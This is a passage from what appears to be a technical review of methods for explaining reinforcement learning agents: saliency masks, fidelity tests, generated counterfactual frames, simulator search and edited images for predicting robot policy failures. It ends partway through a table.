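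Replacing an object with background tests whether its presence matters to the agent, and sometimes produces a frame the game could draw. Erasing the ball in Pong can produce such a frame because the screen has no ball for a moment after each point, but the game always draws both paddles during a rally, so erasing one then can't. In Breakout, erasing a brick leaves a hole like those the game often draws, but the score on the screen would be too low for the number of missing bricks. To match a state edit, the background also has to cover the whole object in every frame of the stack.

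The effect of a mask also depends on how the agent was trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) presents agents that always receive frames with the background details masked out, so a plain fill is not unusual to them.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the choice of replacement matters even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a dim pixel has brightness 0.1 and weight 5, and a bright pixel has brightness 1 and weight 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.5 for the dim pixel and 1 for the bright one, so the bright pixel looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 2.5 for the dim pixel and 0.5 for the bright one, so the dim pixel looks more important.

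### Testing the maps

A saliency map is faithful if the pixels it ranks highest are the ones the output depends on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the two usual tests. A deletion test sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest ranked, and the output should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. In both tests, the map's score is the area under the curve that plots the output as pixels are changed.

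In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran what they believed was the first such comparison for deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods, including the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, and occlusion sensitivity, which slides a plain square across the frame.

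As a sanity check, they first replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, to see whether the maps changed. For the blur method, randomising the output layer made little difference, which is a bad sign because that layer affects the decision most directly. Replacing the blur with black circles didn't help, but scoring only the chosen action did. So the fault lay in the score rather than the blur, which supports Puri and colleagues' complaint.

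For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues started from a frame of solid black or random noise and uncovered 84 of its 7,056 positions at a time. They measured the chosen action's Q-value as a multiple of its value for the original frame. These are the average grades for Ms. Pac-Man:

| How the map was made | Test starts from black | Test starts from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
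| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The grades vary a lot from frame to frame, but maps made with black squares easily beat a random map when the test starts from black and lose to it when the test starts from noise. The reverse is true of maps made with grey squares. Although Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings, no method did well in every version of the test.

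They also measured how far the chosen action's Q-value was above the average for all actions. With black fills and a black starting frame, SARFA did best on this measure in three of the four games. None of the SARFA maps they inspected for Ms. Pac-Man marked the score display, though the other methods' maps often did. This makes sense, since the score indicates how well the game is going but doesn't help the agent choose a turn.

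### Learning the mask

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network, VisionMask, to draw the masks. The paper appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025. For each action i, VisionMask produces a mask mᵢ with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the agent receives

sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

where r is the replacement. The agent itself stays fixed. Training pushes VisionMask towards masks that make the agent choose the intended action, that cover a small area, and that leave the rest of the frame so uninformative that all actions become about equally likely. With a blur, a researcher finds out which patches change the output when they are spoiled one at a time. VisionMask looks for a small part of the frame that is enough, on its own, to produce the action.

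The replacement varies by game. For Seaquest, Zuo and colleagues use a picture of the empty sea with an empty oxygen bar, close to something the game could draw. For VizDoom they use black, which leaves holes in the 3D scene. For Ms. Pac-Man they use blue, although Huber and colleagues treated black as that game's background. Zuo and colleagues also say that Iyer and colleagues used a grey fill, but that fill was the background colour. Even with a perfect background, blending at a weight of 0.5 leaves the object half-transparent.

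Zuo and colleagues first measured how often the agent chose the same action for the masked frame as for the original. In Super Mario Bros., the rate was 95.9% with VisionMask and 16.9% with both the blur method and SARFA. In Seaquest, it was 99.6% with VisionMask, 44.6% with the blur method and 44.8% with SARFA. The comparison favors VisionMask because it was trained on almost exactly this task, with the same agent. The other two methods rank regions and were not designed to produce masks that an agent could play from.

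VisionMask also did best on insertion in all six environments and on deletion in five. The choice of fill again affected the results. In Super Mario Bros., the background fill gave an insertion grade of 67.5%, compared with 51.7% for black. On deletion, where lower is better, black did better, with 16.8% compared with 20.4%.

In what the paper calls counterfactual analysis, the researchers make observation edits by erasing something that the mask highlights, then record the agent's new action. When they erased a piranha plant, Mario's action changed from moving left to jumping right. In another scene, they erased a brick wall, which changed the action, and then the ground behind Mario, which didn't. This shows that not every erasure changes the agent's action.

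The Seaquest example is stronger evidence than the Enduro one. In Seaquest, the submarine was about to dive with a full tank. With half of the oxygen bar erased, the agent moved left along the surface instead. The game shows a half-full bar at the surface while the tank refills, so this is decent evidence that the agent tracks the bar. In the racing game Enduro, Zuo and colleagues erased most of a track that bent to the right, and the agent switched from steering right to steering left. They concluded that the bend was the main reason it had steered right. But the game never shows a race without a track, and the agent's response to a missing track doesn't show how it would respond to a straight one.

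### Impossible frames in the fidelity tests

Insertion and deletion tests consist almost entirely of frames that no game would draw. Huber and colleagues' agents received scattered pixels on black or on noise, and sometimes gave the fully covered frame a higher value than the real one. Every curve ends at 1, the value for the original frame, so an average of 3.08 in the table means that the agent often valued partly covered frames far above the complete one. A map can therefore earn a high grade by uncovering pixels that make the agent greatly overestimate the value. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all the methods in the main comparison when the test started from noise and measured the preference for the chosen action.

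Picard and colleagues measured the problem in image classifiers by checking how far each edited image lay from familiar ones in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion grade came from highly unfamiliar images. The deletion grade came mostly from more ordinary images, but its ranking of methods changed much more with the replacement. The replacements that removed information best also produced the strangest images, and many still led the classifier to confidently name a class when they filled the whole picture. *Back to the Baseline* proposes computing a separate replacement for each network, which improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, still lists the replacement among the choices that affect the results of such tests.

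For Atari agents, a tester could erase whole objects in the map's order of importance and fill the gaps with background. More of the edited frames would then be ones the game can draw, at least until the tester erased a paddle.

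## Counterfactual frames from generative models

With a generative model, a researcher picks an action the agent didn't take, such as "move right", and the model generates a counterfactual frame meant to make the agent choose that action. The researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand which object to test, as they would when erasing an object from a frame. If the only difference in the new frame is a missing alien, that alien may have kept the agent from moving right.

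For that conclusion to hold, the frame has to look enough like the game for a person to interpret it. It should also show a situation that can occur in play, or the agent's response may not carry over to ordinary play. The agent also has to choose the intended action when given the frame, which is what validity measures. A frame can have one of these properties and lack the others.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain an agent's choice through an altered state. Three of them use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

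### Hiding the action from the encoder

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) introduced the earliest of these generators in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They treat a trained Atari agent as two parts, the larger of which turns the frame stack into a list of 256 numbers, z. The final layer, π, turns z into a probability for each action. They keep the agent fixed while training further networks on 25 million steps of its play.

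An encoder, E, compresses the newest frame, s, into 16 numbers. A generator, G, then redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities, and training reduces the squared error

‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖²

The plan is to change the action probabilities afterwards and see how G's drawing of the frame changes. When trained on this error alone, though, G made no use of the probabilities, because the encoding was enough to redraw the frame. Olson and colleagues therefore added a discriminator that learns to predict the action probabilities from E(s), and trained E to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. If an agent shoots whenever an alien is overhead, for example, E has to leave that alien out of its 16 numbers, and G has to draw it or not depending on the probability of shooting.

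A weight, λ, controls how strongly training pushes E to hide the action. Low values give changes that are almost invisible, and high values give distorted frames. Olson and colleagues set λ to 50 for most agents but raised it to 100 for one, so that the changes would be easier to see. Because the size of a change depends partly on the chosen λ, it is a poor measure of how much an object matters to the agent.

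The method also needs a suitable set of new probabilities. Setting "move right" to 100% could give G an input unlike anything the agent produces, and so a poor image. Olson and colleagues instead train a Wasserstein autoencoder, which compresses z to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. Its training keeps similar internal states close together and leaves few gaps between them, so a point near a familiar one usually decodes to something plausible. Starting from the point w₀ for the current frame, they search for a point w that minimises

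‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

where p(a′) is the probability of the intended action once w has passed back through the autoencoder and π. The first term penalises distance, and the second falls as the intended action becomes more likely. For example, suppose three points lie at squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 and give the action probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their totals are −0.59, −1.11 and −0.30, so the search prefers the point at 0.5.

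G takes the probabilities from that point, along with E(s), and generates the counterfactual frame. The agent never receives this frame during the search. The search finds an internal state that would lead to the intended action, but the generated frame is not guaranteed to put the agent in that state.

Small objects such as bullets are also hard to reproduce, because they cover so few pixels that the background dominates the squared error. Ignoring errors of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 helped G to keep the bullets in Space Invaders, but they still disappear occasionally. Olson and colleagues point out that this could matter more in Pong. A generator that loses the ball would be little use for testing whether an agent tracks the ball or the opposing paddle.

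Some generated frames break the rules of the game. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, an early version of the same work, criticised methods that swap or fill in regions of an image because such edits easily violate the rules that Atari images obey. Yet the generator drew the Seaquest frame with two submarines mentioned earlier, although no training frame contained two. The encoding probably indicated the old position while the new action probabilities indicated another, and a pixel-by-pixel error does not enforce the rule that a player has only one submarine. If an agent did change its action on this frame, the cause could be the new submarine, the old one, or the unfamiliar combination. The *Survey* reproduces a similar failure from Ms. Pac-Man, a frame in which the agent is supposed to move left but Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

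### Generated frames and real ones

Olson and colleagues first tested whether their generated frames looked real. Thirty people played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 still images from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated frames 4.00. Frames from a cut-down version, without the encoder, the discriminator or the autoencoder, averaged 1.93. The difference between generated and real frames was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart, because the gap was almost a full point and there were only 30 raters.

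In a second study, 60 people tried to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from a flawed one. Olson and colleagues had trained the flawed agent with the part of the screen showing its own green ship covered, so it never received the ship's position. The two agents scored about the same. Participants watched a video of each agent, said which they thought was flawed, studied ten explanations for each and answered again.

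Half of the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw real frames from a recording of 25 million steps. For each original frame, the researchers looked at the recorded frames where the agent had taken a different action and picked the one whose internal numbers, z, were most similar to the original's.

| Explanations | Correct after the video | Correct after the explanations | Identified the exact flaw |
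|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

A participant guessing at random would identify the exact flaw 12.5% of the time, so the real frames barely helped participants identify it. The fall from 63% to 47% represents only five people and is not statistically significant. The number of wrong answers stayed at nine, while the number of people who said they couldn't tell rose from two to seven, so the real frames seem to have confused people more than misled them.

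The recorded frames were perfectly realistic but often very different from the originals, because even 25 million steps frequently contained no close match. The closest frame might have an extra alien on the far side of the screen, be missing many aliens, or show a newly reset game. With so many differences, participants couldn't tell which mattered. The ship had often moved as well, which hid the flaw. In the generated frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, so an attentive participant could work out that the agent was ignoring the ship.

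The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the two groups sometimes saw explanations of different actions. Olson and colleagues chose the actions to show each method at its best. For the generated frames, they chose the alternative action that required the largest internal change, since smaller changes often left the picture the same. For the recorded frames, they chose the action with the closest match.

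### Translating frames from one action to another

In 2023 a group led by Tobias Huber, who had also led the saliency benchmark on Atari agents, published a simpler generator. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, sort frames by what the agent does in them. If π(s) is the action the agent chooses in frame s, the set for action aᵢ is

Aᵢ = {s : π(s) = aᵢ}

Making a counterfactual frame then means translating an image from one set to another, much as existing networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. Huber and colleagues adapted StarGAN, an image-translation network that can handle more than two sets.

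Its generator receives a frame and an intended action. The discriminator has one output that learns to separate generated frames from real ones, and another that learns to predict the agent's action from a frame. The generator learns to draw frames that pass as real and that the second output assigns to the intended action, a′. A further term,

‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

penalises the generator if translating a frame to a′ and then back to the original action, a, fails to recover the original frame. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

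The agent labels the training frames but has no other role in training the generator. The discriminator stands in for the agent, and errors in its predictions can lead the generator to produce frames that suit the discriminator but not the agent. *SAFE-RL* (2024) raises a similar concern about misleading labels, and argues that both generators search a huge space of images with no guidance about where to make changes. It uses saliency maps to provide that guidance, so a bad map would presumably misdirect the generator.

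Huber and colleagues prepared their data more carefully than Olson and colleagues had. They left out frames where the agent had acted at random, removed duplicates and balanced the number of frames for each action. Without these steps, validity for one Ms. Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%. They then compared the two generators on five agents:

| Agent | Possible actions | Validity, earlier generator | Validity, GANterfactual-RL |
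|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, normal rewards | 5 | 28% | 59% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 5 | 20% | 49% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 5 | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 6 | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 6 | 17% | 53% |

If the intended actions were spread evenly and the agent's response were unrelated to them, validity would be 20% with five actions and about 17% with six. The earlier generator therefore did about as well as chance for four of the five agents. Huber and colleagues suggest this is because its training never directly requires the final pixels to produce the intended action.

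In the flawed-agent study, people rated the earlier generator's Space Invaders frames as fairly realistic and used them to spot the flawed agent 90% of the time, even though such frames rarely produce the intended action. Huber and colleagues explain that participants only had to notice which object never changed. The same frames would be much less reliable for answering a question such as how far away an alien has to be before the agent stops shooting.

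### Four copies of one frame

Both generators produce a single image, but the agents need a stack of four. Olson and colleagues trained their generator on the current frame only, as did Huber and colleagues, who reasoned that the newest frame generally influences the decision most. Huber and colleagues then measured validity by giving the agent a stack of four copies of each generated frame. Every figure in the table above therefore measures how an agent responds when nothing on the screen is moving, which hardly ever happens during play.

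Suppose a generator removes a ghost from Ms. Pac-Man and the agent turns left instead of right. The agent may have turned left because the ghost was gone, or because nothing else in the stack of frames was moving. A motionless stack may also hide the effect of an edit that would change the agent's action if the frames showed motion.

A simple control would be to copy each unaltered frame four times and count how often the agent changes its action. If it did so for 30% of the frames, for instance, some of the apparent successes would probably have come from the lack of motion. The validity tables in *GANterfactual-RL* include no such baseline. Both generators went through the same test, so the comparison between them is informative, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

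Participants in Olson and colleagues' study could also click on the original frame to play the three game steps before it, but the counterfactual was always a still image.

A researcher can avoid the problem when the generated change is simple. If the new frame differs only in a missing ghost, the researcher can erase that ghost from all four real frames and test the agent on the result. The generated frame is then used only to choose the edit, and the evidence comes from the edited stack. More complicated changes would require a generator that draws the whole stack at once and keeps the motion consistent.

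### Three Ms. Pac-Man agents

Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether counterfactual frames could help people understand what an agent is trying to do, which is harder than spotting a blind agent. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first received the game's normal rewards, which are highest for eating ghosts while they are blue. The second earned points only for eating power pills, the large pills that turn the ghosts blue. The third earned a small reward for every step it survived.

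Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point for an agent if they picked the right object and no wrong ones, for a maximum of 3. People who saw only the original frames averaged 0.8. Those who also saw frames from the earlier generator averaged 1.18, and those who also saw frames from GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65. GANterfactual-RL's advantage over both other conditions was statistically significant.

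Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers selected participants. They recruited 30 people for each condition and excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactual frames, a rule that couldn't apply to the group without them. After all exclusions, 23 people remained in the GANterfactual-RL group and all 30 in the group with no counterfactuals, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more attentive on average. The answer key is also indirect, because the researchers derived it from the rewards they had set, and an agent doesn't necessarily track the object that its reward was meant to emphasise.

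The better understanding didn't help people choose between agents. All three groups did about equally well at picking which agent they would want to play for them to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues think this choice also requires knowledge of the game, since people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. The survival agent lasted about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the agent with normal rewards lasted about 708 steps and scored 2,036.

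People who saw counterfactual frames were no more satisfied with the explanations than people who didn't, and those who saw the earlier generator's frames were significantly less satisfied. Some complained about visual artifacts.

### Searching only through play

*RACCER*, by Jasmina Gajcin and Ivana Dusparic, searches for counterfactual states in the simulator instead of generating them with a model. It starts from the agent's current state, x, and tries sequences of actions until it reaches a state x′ in which the agent would choose the intended action. Every state it finds is reachable from x, because the simulator got there by running those actions.

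The method scores a sequence of actions, A, in three ways, and lower is better for each:

- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability, from a softmax over the Q-values, that the agent itself would take all of those actions.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the sequence ends in a state where the agent chooses the intended action. The method estimates this by running the sequence several times, since chance events can change the outcome.

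The loss is a weighted sum of these scores. Suppose the weights are all 1 and a sequence can have at most 20 actions. One sequence has 3 actions, which the agent would take with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and it succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. Its loss is 0.15 + 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.25. Another has 6 actions, each with probability 0.9, and succeeds in 9 runs out of 10. Its loss is 0.30 + 0.47 + 0.10 = 0.87. The search ranks the longer sequence higher because the agent is much more likely to follow it.

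Gajcin and Dusparic compared this search with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls block the way and can grow back. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a board to reach a goal, and its moves sometimes fail on icy squares.

| Measure | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
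|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a counterfactual | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| State obeys the game's rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability score (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, since it searches inside the game and discards any state where the agent doesn't choose the intended action. In Frozen Lake, every state from GANterfactual-RL obeyed the rules of the game, but fewer than half produced the intended action. All the generated states got the worst possible reachability score, which Gajcin and Dusparic assigned when they couldn't find a state in a depth-limited search tree starting from the original. Such a state might still be reachable by a longer route or from another starting point, so this test is narrower than the definition by Witty and colleagues.

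RACCER found no counterfactual in 123 of 500 GridWorld cases, but in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never have taken the intended action. For instance, the agent never needs to move left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. RACCER's failures can therefore be informative, whereas a generator will produce a "move left" image even in this case.

In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's states correctly predicted 76.19% of the agent's actions in new situations, compared with 70.94% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is statistically significant but small. When choosing between two agents with different preferences, the RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62%. That difference was not significant, and guessing would have given 50%. *ACTER* (2024) searches for ways an agent could have avoided a failure. Users preferred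 its counterfactuals but diagnosed failures no better with them than with simpler explanations, and the paper warns that counterfactuals can create false confidence.

Requiring x′ to be reachable makes it harder to find out what the agent tracks. RACCER reaches x′ by continuing the game, so by then the agent may have moved and a tree may have grown back, and the agent's new action could be a response to either change.

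### A simulated bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) repeated the comparison on a more practical task. Self-adaptive systems change their behaviour as conditions change. In this one, an agent moves bikes between five docking stations to prevent shortages, and receives 38 numbers describing the stations, the weather and the day. The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to work on lists of numbers instead of images, and added two faster versions of RACCER. One, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led the agent to a different decision.

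Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods on 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot. A generated state counted as plausible if the number of bikes held, the number lent out and the shortage at each station were all within that station's capacity. GANterfactual-RL produced plausible states 82% of the time, and all three versions of RACCER always did. The researchers attribute the failures to the generator not accounting for how the features affect one another. GANterfactual-RL's states also differed from the originals in about 69% of their features, compared with 31% for the original version of RACCER.

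The generator is much faster once trained. Training took roughly 14 to 16 hours, and each counterfactual then took less than a millisecond. The RACCER versions needed no training but took 35 to 191 seconds per counterfactual. A user who wants an immediate explanation of a surprising decision might reasonably prefer the generator and filter out the implausible states.

A state can count as plausible in this test without being reachable. The three rules check each station separately, so a state could pass all of them with more bikes in total than the system owns. Any change of action also counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a change to a particular action. The comparison included no user study, so it doesn't show which explanations people would find more helpful.

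### Realistic, reachable and valid

Olson and colleagues did not judge their frames by the probability of the intended action, because that probability can be high for images that people immediately recognise as fake and for adversarial images, in which changes too small to see alter the network's output. An adversarial Pong frame would look normal to a person and change the agent's action, but the game would almost certainly never draw those exact pixels.

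*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, likewise lists validity, closeness to real data and respect for causal relationships as separate requirements. Its example is advising someone to get a master's degree without getting older. Many people of the same age have such a degree, so the description is realistic, but the person can't follow the advice. The states in Frozen Lake that obeyed the rules but were missing from the search tree may have the same problem.

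A method can also guarantee that its counterfactual states are valid without guaranteeing that the game can reach them. *STACHE* (2025) changes an agent's state variables one small step at a time and records the nearest states where the action changes, though ordinary play may never produce those states.

| Example | Looks real to people | Play can reach it | Agent takes the intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
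| Adversarial image | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Olson and colleagues' frames for the normal Space Invaders agent | Fairly, 4.00 out of 6 | Not measured | 18% of the time |
| Recorded frame from real play | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the recorded move was random |
| State found by *STACHE* | Not measured | Not necessarily | Yes, or some other new action |
| State found by *RACCER* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

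Even a frame with all three properties may not show what an agent tracks, because it may differ from the original in too many ways. Recorded frames and RACCER's states both have this weakness. The generators' main advantage is that they keep most of the picture the same. But they blur the picture and leave out objects, so a generated frame seldom matches the renderer's output exactly. It would have to match exactly for a state edit to give the same answer.

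### Newer generators

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that has learned a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The researchers train a second network on the same recordings in reverse to predict the earlier state from the later state and the action. Given an action the user wanted the agent to take, the second network generates the scene that should have come before that action.

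Singh and colleagues tested this with agents that made coffee in a fictional kitchen. They trained the agents to depend on one fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed objects so that the agents failed. Participants who saw the generated scenes identified the cause of failure 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who didn't. The scenes clearly helped, but perhaps because they resembled the training layout and let people spot what had changed. The researchers report no test of whether the agent takes the intended action when given the generated image, so the validity of these images is unknown.

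Diffusion models turn random noise into an image in many small steps. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), they have largely replaced GANs for making counterfactual images, which a classifier would label differently from the originals. Work on agents has mostly used them for other purposes. Sun and colleagues use diffusion to alter an agent's observations in order to attack it. *Look Back* (2026) starts from a recorded episode and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, given the same chance events. This is the reverse of a counterfactual frame, because the researcher changes the action and the model predicts the images. Closer to the experiments here, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a diffusion-based editor to change a driving model's front-camera image, then reruns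 the model with its other inputs fixed.

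## Adding and removing objects with image editors

An image editor lets the researcher choose what to change, unlike the generators trained to flip an agent's action. To remove an object by in-painting, the researcher marks the region it covers, and a program fills that region to match its surroundings. To add an object, the researcher pastes in a picture of it or has an image model draw one. Both edits resemble masking, but they fill the region with plausible scene content instead of a blur or a flat colour.

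Many recent editors take an image and a written instruction, such as "add a trash can", and don't require a mask. They may redraw the whole image, so pixels far from the new object can change too.

### What a convincing fill can get wrong

Suppose a camera records a table where a mug hides half of a wooden block, and a spoon leans against the mug. An image editor removes the mug and fills the gap with tabletop and block. The mug's shadow may remain because it lay outside the gap, and the spoon is still tilted but has nothing to lean on. The editor also generates the hidden half of the block, which may not match the real one, and a robot that plans its grasp from the block's outline will act on the generated shape. If the robot has a second camera on its wrist, that camera's images still show the mug, and so do any earlier frames in the robot's input.

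The editor can also add an object at the wrong scale. An object's size in a picture depends on its real size divided by its distance, so a 10-centimetre mug one metre away looks as big as a 5-centimetre mug half a metre away. One picture may not be enough to tell the two mugs apart. A second camera view would be enough, but if the editor draws the mug separately in each view, the two pictures may not be consistent with any single mug.

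Flat games like Pong avoid most of these problems because they have one view, no shadows, and objects that stay the same size wherever they move. A researcher who copies the game's own pixels can often exactly match what the renderer would draw.

### Extra pellets and extra Pac-Men

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, suspected that their Atari agent had memorised where objects appeared during training. Their network compares each screen with a set of learned reference points, each tied to one action and one expected return. When they decoded the reference points for the game Ms. Pac-Man into images, they saw yellow blobs in many places, apparently remembered positions of the player's character.

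In one test, a game had an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent made its usual moves and left the pellet uneaten. In a Space Invaders test, a triangular formation of ships was turned upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear the ships.

The extra pellet was probably one that a human player had avoided eating, rather than an object pasted into the image. According to the paper's supplement, the software gave no access to the game's state, so a person had to play the game into the required position. The pellet therefore belongs to a reachable state that the agent doesn't normally visit, so the agent's response is fair evidence of how well it generalises. The failure to clear the ships is more convincing, because a good player might leave one pellet for later.

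The supplement also describes a true image edit. Annasamy and Sycara combined real frames from different moments, in which the agent had chosen four different actions, by keeping the brightest value of each pixel. Ms. Pac-Man therefore appeared in several places at once, and the network responded strongly for all four actions. They acknowledged that the combined image isn't a valid state, but took this response as a sign that the network picks out separate regions of the board without modelling how objects relate. But the game never shows two Ms. Pac-Men, so training gave the network no reason to learn what a second one means, and a network that handled every real frame well might respond the same way.

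### Predicting a robot's failures from edited photographs

To test how a robot performs with a trash can beside its table, someone has to put one there and run the robot many times, because a real room has no state file to edit. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of such trials from edited photographs alone.

Their robot arm picks up objects from a pink mat, guided by an overhead camera and one on its wrist. They tested two policies, both trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning. A motion planner produced more than 3,000 example grasps, and the policies learned to reproduce its movements from the camera images. The plain policy generates every movement with a diffusion model, while the hybrid policy can also choose a point in space and have a planner move the arm there. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials.

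The definition of tracking applies to these policies as it does to Atari agents, but their experience is narrower. They learned only from a planner's demonstrations, with one mat colour and fixed lighting, and never went through a stage of performing badly, so even a small edit may be unfamiliar to them.

The researchers chose twelve changes: red, green or blue lighting, a red, green or blue mat, a black or white trash can, a laptop, a candle, a person near the table, and a different table height. For each change, they made 100 edited observations from photographs taken at the start of an episode. Imagen 3, an image model from Google, produced four versions of each edit. Gemini Pro 1.5, a model that can interpret images, then chose the best version or rejected all four.

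Some of the edits differ from the real changes in ways that could matter. The coloured-lighting edits leave the shadows unchanged. The editor handles the two cameras separately, so a trash can added to the overhead picture doesn't match the one in the wrist picture. The prompts tell the editor not to let new objects cover anything on the mat, but the real new objects partly hid others. For table height, the prompt tells the editor to recolour the mat, and the researchers then zoom in on the table. Unless the real table also changed colour, this is a fat-hand edit, because it changes colour as well as apparent height.

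The prediction depends on how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. Let φ(o) be the list of numbers with which the policy internally represents an observation o. The anomaly score s(o) is the average distance from φ(o) to its k nearest neighbours among ordinary training images:

s(o) = (1/k) Σᵢ [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))]

Here cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The researchers set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's failure rate under ordinary conditions, about 35%. The predicted failure rate after a change is the share of edited images above the same threshold. For example, if 80 of 100 images with blue lighting exceed it, the predicted failure rate is 80% and the predicted success rate is 20%.

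Majumdar and colleagues then physically made the twelve changes and ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 trials in total. They also ran the anomaly detector on real photographs from these trials, which separates the detector's errors from the image editor's.

| Measure | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with real results, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
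| Average error in predicted success, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation with real results, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error in predicted success, real photographs | 20 points | 21 points |

The method correctly predicted that the extra objects and the person would hardly affect the hybrid policy, lighting and mat colour would affect it moderately, and table height would affect it most. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%. Few people would have guessed this drop from the variety of object positions in the training data.

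The paper describes an error of 19 points as roughly what noise would produce with about 20 trials, but that seems too high. At a true success rate of 50%, the average error from 20 trials is about 9 points, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the errors in the plain policy's predictions. The edited images did no worse overall than real photographs, but there were five times as many of them, which made their predictions less noisy.

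The researchers used the predictions to decide which new demonstrations to collect. They collected about an hour of them for each of the three changes under which the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst: blue lighting, a blue mat and a new table height. After further training, success under those changes rose by a factor of 2 to 7. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under the other mat and lighting colours, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

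The method gives weaker evidence of what a policy tracks, because it never measures the policy's action. An edit can change the internal representation a lot without changing the arm's movement. Visible flaws in an edit could also make an image seem unfamiliar and so raise the predicted failure rate, even if the same change to the real scene would be harmless. A change that isn't visible, such as making an object heavier without altering its appearance, can't affect the prediction.

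### Running the edited scene forward

An edited photograph can only test an agent's first decision. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) continued the scene with Veo 2, a Google video model that they had trained further on robot recordings. The adapted model takes an image and a planned series of robot positions, and generates the frames that should follow.

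The robot has two arms and four cameras. Its policies take images and a written instruction, and they too learned by imitation, from demonstrations in which people controlled robots remotely over 12 months. Each test has five steps:

1. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes the overhead photograph.
2. Another version of Veo 2 generates matching pictures for the other three cameras.
3. The policy chooses its movements from the four pictures, and the video model generates what the cameras would see next.
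4. The policy responds to the generated frames, and the loop continues for 8 seconds.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

Generating the other views from the edited one works clearly better than editing each camera's image separately. The researchers also rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects and ran the robot in them. They tested four kinds of change, shown here with the predicted effect on their best policy.

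| Change | What the researchers added | Predicted drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Small distractor | One of five soft toys, 3–4 inches long | Among the smallest |
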